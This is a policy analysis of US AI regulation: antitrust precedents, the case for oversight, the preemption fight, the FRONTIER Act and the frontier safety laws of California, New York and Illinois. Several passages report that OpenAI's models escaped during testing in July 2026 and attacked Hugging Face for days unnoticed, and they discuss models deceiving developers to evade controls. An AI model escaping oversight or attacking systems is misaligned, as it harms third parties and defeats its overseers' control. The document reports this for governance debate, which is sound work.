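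Sitaraman doesn't discuss RCA, the case that best supports Atkinson's argument. The US Navy encouraged the founding of RCA in 1919 to keep radio in American hands, so the company began as something close to a national champion. A 1958 settlement required it to license its radio and television patents to American firms royalty-free. RCA could still charge foreign companies, so it looked for customers abroad, especially in Japan. Atkinson concludes that the settlement helped Japanese manufacturers take over the American television market. The settlement probably contributed, but RCA chose to license its technology abroad and also lost large sums on mainframe computers and videodiscs.

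These histories rule out the most sweeping claims. An antitrust case against a dominant company need not cost the country its lead, since American computing flourished after the case against IBM. Nor does a breakup always produce strong domestic successors, as happened with telephone equipment. RCA's experience suggests that if a court made Google share data or models with its rivals, foreign companies might benefit too, unless the order excluded them, as the 2022 bill would have done.

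A judge can't use these histories to predict what a breakup would do to an AI company. Exchange rates, foreign subsidies and bad management all changed at the same time, and nobody knows how AT&T or RCA would have fared if the government had left them alone. AT&T was also a near-monopoly, while several American developers already compete to build the best model. The effects took ten or twenty years to appear, much longer than the lead of six to nine months that Sacks estimated. None of the cases involved a duty to test a product or report an accident, so they aren't evidence for or against laws such as California's.

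### Danger from the technology itself

People who fear the technology would want oversight even if a hundred small companies built it. The scholar who argued in The Conversation that Chinese developers rely partly on copying ranks an unregulated American industry as a greater danger to the United States than a surge in Chinese capabilities. Business Standard also ran that article, as *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm US security* (2026).

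Most of the evidence concerns misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that foreign users, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. It also described five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Google had found hackers and spies with links to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its Gemini models. Improving an American model therefore also makes it more useful to the country's adversaries, unless the developer stops them.

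The article doesn't estimate the size of either threat, so its ranking of them is a judgment. Anthropic and Google also found these users without a federal law requiring it. A hostile user they shut out may be able to download an open Chinese model, which no company can monitor. Oversight adds more when a developer fails to notice a problem. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for days in July 2026, and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

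Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued since before these incidents that the companies' own promises are not enough. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), which he wrote with Blair Levin, argues that a voluntary code protects the public only as well as its least careful member does, and that nobody can enforce it. Without common standards, a company that cuts corners keeps the profit while the rest of society bears the damage. Senator Adam Schiff said in October 2026 that a developer that puts safety first may fall behind those that don't, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

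Wheeler and Levin want companies and civil society to develop standards under government supervision, with audits, penalties, and market rewards for companies that exceed the minimum. This is roughly how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority works, with the industry developing a code for its own conduct and the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing it. Similarly, an industry-led group that works to prevent blackouts answers to a federal energy regulator. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) criticized the White House accord of September 2026 for leaving the companies free to set the scope of their own oversight.

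Sacks's alternative, product liability, involves enforcement, but it works best when the company can pay. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* puts Anthropic's expected valuation near $2 trillion and argues that no fund or insurer could compensate for a catastrophe. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could lose everything and still leave others to bear four-fifths of the loss. Liability therefore gives such a company too little reason to prevent the largest accidents, however strict the courts are. This objection has little force for ordinary defects.

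The American nuclear industry is the best counterexample to Wheeler's pessimism. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies founded an institute whose experts inspect one another's plants, and nuclear power became safer and more profitable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). The article's author, who sits on the institute's advisory board, warns that inspectors who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He or she also thinks that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter government regulation, and doubts that AI companies have this fear. A federal commission could also shut down a nuclear plant regardless of the institute's opinion, so peer review worked alongside compulsory regulation, much as Wheeler and Levin propose for AI.

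### Whether more competitors would take less care

The two cases for oversight can conflict. More AI companies could bring more innovation, but they might also race harder and take less care. The gain from more competition is uncertain, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX already compete in models. Concentration may be a bigger problem in computing power and data. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) describes scholars' worries about concentration in both, as well as in large models.

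Extra competitors add risk partly through their number alone. Suppose each frontier developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is about 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and about 40% with ten. If good oversight halved each developer's risk, the chance with ten would still be about 22%, higher than with three and no oversight. Pressure to be first could raise each company's risk further.

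Some competition remedies, however, would not add a frontier developer. If a court separated Instagram from Meta, the number of companies training the most advanced models would stay the same. Splitting an AI laboratory in two would be riskier, because it would create two sets of model weights to guard and two teams trying to release first.

Anthropic once hoped that competition would push companies to outdo one another on safety. Amodei decided in 2026 that this wasn't enough and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety and a slower pace. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, can forbid. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement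 to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based the complaint on the companies' public statements.

Competition officials of both parties distrusted the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and existing policy partly supports him. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions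 that this statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or a release date.

A public rule would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress required three months of tests before the release of any frontier model, each company would follow the law without making a deal with its rivals. Careful developers would no longer lose ground to American competitors that test less, and a newcomer could not win customers by skipping the tests. Companies outside American jurisdiction could still move faster, so the rule would do less to reduce competitive pressure from China than pressure among American companies.

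In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, asks Congress to consider mandatory tests, independent supervision and the breakup of AI giants that control a critical technology together with its inputs and distribution. She argues that a dominant company that controls all three can have conflicts of interest. Concentration also makes it harder to find independent testers. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. A breakup alone wouldn't change that, because the successor companies would still employ the experts and own the machines. To test models independently, the government would still have to pay for its own staff and computing power.

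## The proposal for one narrow federal law in place of state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argue that Congress can oversee the most powerful models without burdening the rest of the AI industry. Their bill would bind only the few developers that spend the most on frontier models, and it would replace state laws on the same subject so that these developers follow one set of rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the bill, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that it spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

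Congress could adopt either part of this plan alone. It could regulate large developers and leave state law in place, or it could displace state law without writing federal rules to replace it. Republican leaders tried to do the second for most of 2025.

### Attempts to override state laws

In summer 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years by threatening their federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to cut the moratorium from that year's budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, proposed the amendment that removed it. The consumer group Public Citizen attributed the moratorium's defeat to an alliance of both parties, social conservatives, doctors and parents' groups, many of whom cared far more about children's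 safety online than about frontier models.

Trump tried again in November, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures because Congress regards it as a bill it must pass. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the party would consider it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that this attempt also failed. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, saw little agreement in Washington on what federal rules should look like. In *The Preemption Fight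 Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) described competing proposals that overlapped instead of forming a single standard.

After two attempts failed in Congress, Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, a new Justice Department task force does nothing but contest state AI laws, and a state whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" loses its claim to the federal broadband money that remains after network construction. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the order could work only through the courts or by pressuring states.

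Legal pressure may have led Colorado to change its AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the rewrite. Without a ruling, a state that refuses to change its law can still argue that the federal government has no case.

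The White House stepped in earlier in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia unseated a senator from his own party with 69.5% of the primary vote, so defying the White House on AI does not appear to have hurt him.

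Two federal moves in 2026 also left state laws in force. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a state AI law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law and doesn't bind a judge. Congress has passed no general AI safety statute that a state law could conflict with, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that its older consumer protection powers are enough to preempt state law.

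Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom concluded in June 2026 that preemption needs a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of government involved. Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with hacking abilities, had motivated her. Their bargain gave Obernolte a Democratic sponsor for preemption and Trahan binding duties on developers, which each had failed to get alone.

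### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The two sponsors published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. They then split it up because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills, mostly on research and education, cleared the science committee in July. The safety rules became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

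The bill covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California. It sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of release. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
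- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. About every three months it must also send the government a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also retain a government-licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, and which reports at least every six months.

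OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly belong to the top tier. Because the tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, they also include some companies that a revenue test alone would miss. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent it on training and had $100 million in revenue would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, but would not face the heaviest duties under California's law, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Conversely, a company that has $600 million in annual revenue and trains one frontier model for $200 million would have the heavier duties in California but not under the federal bill.

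The annual auditor checks whether the company kept to its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year. The licensed assessor has to judge whether the plan is good enough. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass if its makers could credibly promise $2 billion in benefits. Many people would want stronger safeguards than that against a trillion-dollar disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the 0.1%.

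Companies would choose and pay both kinds of reviewer, as they do with financial auditors. The bill forbids payment that depends on an auditor's findings, and an assessor can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill shields licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may persuade more organisations to do the work, though it also removes a reason to be thorough.

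A developer that breaks the reporting and planning rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts, so publishing a plan 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports. One filing could therefore serve many states.

The bill does not make a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, so it avoids most of the delay that David Sacks fears from an "FDA for AI". But if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could use emergency powers to suspend its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully defies one could be imprisoned for up to ten years. The company could get a hearing within weeks,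 but could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

The bill would also limit the government by making these powers the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that the government can currently use authorities that were not designed for frontier models, without due process for the company. A developer worried about orders under those authorities might therefore prefer this bill to no federal law.

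Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report that its models had escaped in the July 2026 accident, because the bill makes loss of control a reportable incident, with no exception for internal tests. Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin called the accident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a rival bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where this one began. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only once the developer has learned what happened, and OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A report would have warned other companies sooner, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice the escape.

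### How the bill changed between June and July

The July bill differs on most of the main points from the June text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published with it. The sponsors made the bill stricter for the very largest companies and narrowed its effect on the states.

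| Subject | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Licensed organisations audit large developers; the requirement lapses after three years | Yearly audit for large developers, with a licensed assessor as well for very large ones; no end date |
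| Emergency suspension of a model | No such power | The commerce secretary may order it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None in this bill |
| State laws displaced | Any law that specifically regulates model development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

The June draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and put it in charge of licensing auditors. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and authorizes no funds apart from a registration fee. An official with few technical staff would have trouble telling a competent assessor from a lenient one, and the top tier depends on that judgment.

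The June draft's preemption clause covered state laws with little connection to catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) acknowledged that the clause would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. Both would probably survive the July bill, since neither concerns catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) had objected that a law can't cleanly separate a model's development from its use, because developers do the core safety work. If an employer's hiring software discriminates, the developer may be the only one able to correct the model. The July clause avoids much of this problem by naming the three subjects it covers. It also leaves states free to protect minors, regulate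 the use of AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill, the sponsors aimed the clause at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause has at least three weaknesses even if one accepts that aim.

First, the bill would displace more state law than it replaces. The federal duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a smaller company trained a model with dangerous biological capabilities, no federal duty would apply, and no state could require the company to report incidents involving that model. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI". The bill lets the under secretary raise the coverage thresholds but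 not lower them, so regulation could not close the gap. The gap will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

Second, state laws would lapse before the federal ones took their place. The bill sets no delay for the ban on state rules, but it would give large developers up to a year to publish their plans and the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement available from Capitol Releases, but asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Obernolte could accept this change and still keep one national standard as the bill's goal.

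Third, the clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". California could argue that SB 53, which it enacted in 2025, is an existing obligation, though the sponsors imply otherwise in their summary. The law is meant to give companies certainty, but they might spend years in court over this question.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

In November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan changed her position on state laws. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. She may go ahead without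 Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

Obernolte has good reason to hesitate. He wanted uniform rules, and his summary of the bill promised to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In September he still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Under the new outline, the largest developers would take on federal audits and remain subject to any stricter state law. They would face more oversight and a heavier burden than under the original bargain, with less of the uniformity that industry was supposed to get in exchange.

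Supporters of a federal floor, such as Center for American Progress (2025), cite the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards are a baseline and states may adopt stronger ones. But the act treats new cars differently from factories because manufacturers sell the same cars everywhere. Only California may set its own emission standards for new cars, with federal permission, and other states may copy them. An AI model is more like a car than a factory in this respect, so the comparison helps industry more than the Center for American Progress admits. It also suggests a compromise in which companies face at most two standards.

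Opponents of state rules prefer the example of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. That law shows that Congress can preempt one narrow subject cleanly. It's less useful as a guide to safety law, where preemption can do more than reduce a state's revenue. A state that can't require incident reports may not learn about a danger to its residents.

Trahan's new version would create a practical problem, since someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that killed someone, its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its law would cover far fewer incidents. Congress could settle such cases by comparing the laws one duty at a time, so that the state's 24-hour deadline applied to deaths and the federal 72-hour deadline applied to everything else.

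*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel held in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said that preemption for its own sake was "not really an objective" and that companies needed a harmonized national approach. He argued that differing rules weigh most on small businesses and that some services may leave states where compliance is too hard. He also wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before they require one, perhaps with help from existing standards bodies. This is a fair criticism of the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most of the definition to later regulations and to the assessors' own plans.

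Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then resolve direct contradictions between federal and state law as usual. If the federal standard were high enough, few states would have a reason to go further, and companies would get nearly uniform rules without a ban on state laws. This depends on Congress keeping the standard up to date, and the record since 2025 gives little reason to expect that.

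Fiefia, the Utah legislator, also spoke. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and he accepts that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in roughly this way, though it would override the core of his own Utah bill. He objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state law because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he and 202 other state lawmakers had opposed that draft in a joint letter. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July has a narrower ban with no end date, so his worry that states could not respond to new risks applies to fewer laws but for much longer.

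Safety and consumer groups mostly found the sponsors' proposals too weak. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also criticized the draft's preemption clause, while two software industry associations supported the draft. The July bill got a warmer reception, as in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

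Haworth's complaint is partly right. The July bill still contains a ceiling, which prevents a state from acting on a danger that Congress overlooked. But if Congress enacted the 72-hour deadline and the licensed assessments, developers would have binding duties even in the many states that have no frontier safety law. Whether that is a good exchange depends mainly on how many states would otherwise pass strong laws.

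### Whether differing state laws are the main burden

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all the saving would disappear if preemption did not speed up adoption. The estimate also rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and it measures gains to the federal budget rather than what developers spend because California's rules differ from New York's.

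The count of 131 laws is also a poor measure of state regulation of frontier safety, because only three states have the kind of law that the FRONTIER Act targets. Most of the other laws, which concern matters such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children, would remain in force if the bill passed. Schruers's best example of conflicting duties is a set of online safety rules that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it may collect or keep to do so. The bill expressly lets states continue to regulate age verification, so it would leave this conflict, the hardest part of the patchwork, in place.

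A company can comply with rules that differ only in strictness by meeting the strictest one, but it cannot comply with rules that contradict each other. If one state gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, another gives 10, and federal law gives three, a company that always reports within three days complies with all of them, and the extra work is a few more forms. If one rule instead required a company to keep a record that another required it to delete, the company could not comply with both. A careful company can satisfy most of the main frontier duties (publishing a plan, reporting incidents, hiring an auditor) everywhere. According to lawyers at DLA Piper whom Hendrix cites, the June draft appeared to borrow from the three states' laws, which is hard to explain if those laws were unworkable together.

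Butler, who opposed preemption, went further in December 2025, writing that there was "no evidence" that AI companies could not comply with existing laws. That claim was about their ability to comply, not the cost. Still, neither the industry's estimate nor the White House's statements include a figure for what the largest developers lose to differences between state safety laws.

One comparison suggests that differences between state laws aren't developers' main expense. A developer that follows California's law now has 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have three days, and it might also have to give a licensed assessor access to its records and systems. A single national law could easily cost the developer more than the state laws it replaced, because its rules would be stricter.

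Industry's better argument is that developers plan their models and legal staff years ahead and can't know what the next dozen states will require. A company's lawyers might have had to read every one of those 1,134 bills. In Colorado, companies had prepared for a 2024 law that legislators then replaced, although the federal lawsuits added to the uncertainty there. A national ceiling would remove this risk for three subjects. A floor would reduce it only if the federal standard was high enough to discourage states from adding more.

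### Campaign money, public opinion and the new Congress

Both sides of the argument have money. Butler wrote that in 2025 alone AI companies had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political action committees, which raise money for campaigns, but he gave no breakdown. Public First and its opponent Leading the Future spent similar sums in the 2026 midterms. Anthropic helped fund Public First, so some of the money for stricter rules came from a company that those rules would bind. Its support may reflect a sincere fear of the technology or a hope that regulation will hold back competitors, and the spending totals are consistent with both. The totals also omit ordinary lobbying, which continues between elections and which most voters don't see.

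In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Neither result shows whether the public supports preemption. People who want more regulation might accept either a federal or a state law, and an exit poll that combines AI with data centres also reflects anger about electricity bills and construction.

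The election made a federal ceiling much less likely. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He accepts that federal rules can displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

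With 56 senators, Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate, and Trump could veto the result. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. In a letter to Utah, the White House also attacked a bill whose main duties resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. Trump wants preemption more than anything else from an AI law, so Democrats may give up their best means of getting his signature if they replace the ceiling with a floor. At the December panel neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted how far it would go.

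The states are likely to act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could enforce a federal law as well as their states' own laws. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, this time as a state senator, and legislators there are considering whether to require audits.

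## What safety laws demand of large developers and what compliance costs

California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions before training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and California enacted SB 53 exactly a year later. The differences between the two bills show which duties the state thought too heavy. New York and Illinois have since passed laws much like SB 53, so the duties of large developers are now fairly clear, but the cost of meeting them is still uncertain.

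### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting and held large systems to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". By his count, California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he wanted any regulation of them to be based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

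Newsom disagreed with some of what the bill's opponents said. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that California has no role in regulating AI's effects on national security. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

After the veto he convened a group of experts, and state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describe what the new law left out:

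- safety procedures that a developer had to adopt before training a model;
- the ability to shut a model down;
- audits by outsiders;
- a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe;
- a state board to oversee frontier models;
- penalties tied to the cost of a model's computing power.

Newsom's stated reasons don't explain these cuts very well. SB 53 requires less of developers, but it still selects models by computing power, which was his main complaint, and still takes no account of where people use them. His wish for a law that could adapt had some effect. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

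Legislators then eased SB 53's requirements to meet industry objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they dropped audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended further, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes.

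### Duties under the three state laws

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also removed an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

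Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of the definitions in California's SB 53 word for word and keep its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

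| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
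| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration and fee | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The safety plan must explain how a company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how outsiders take part in the assessment, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. None of the laws sets a standard the plan must meet. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can go in the technical document that companies normally publish with a model. About every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

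A company's duty to follow its own safety plan is the one most likely to change its behaviour. If the plan promises to hold back any model that gives expert help with biological weapons until certain safeguards work, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. The company may weaken the plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

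Incident reporting should be rare because the laws define a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the damage was catastrophic or the models had deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception would also have had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. The narrow definition keeps the reporting burden small, but a state may never learn of a serious near miss.

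The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person who complained. In California, once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. New York requires registration instead of providing these protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

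Developers below $500 million in revenue have even lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each frontier model and report critical incidents, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company would not face those fines for ignoring the reporting rules.

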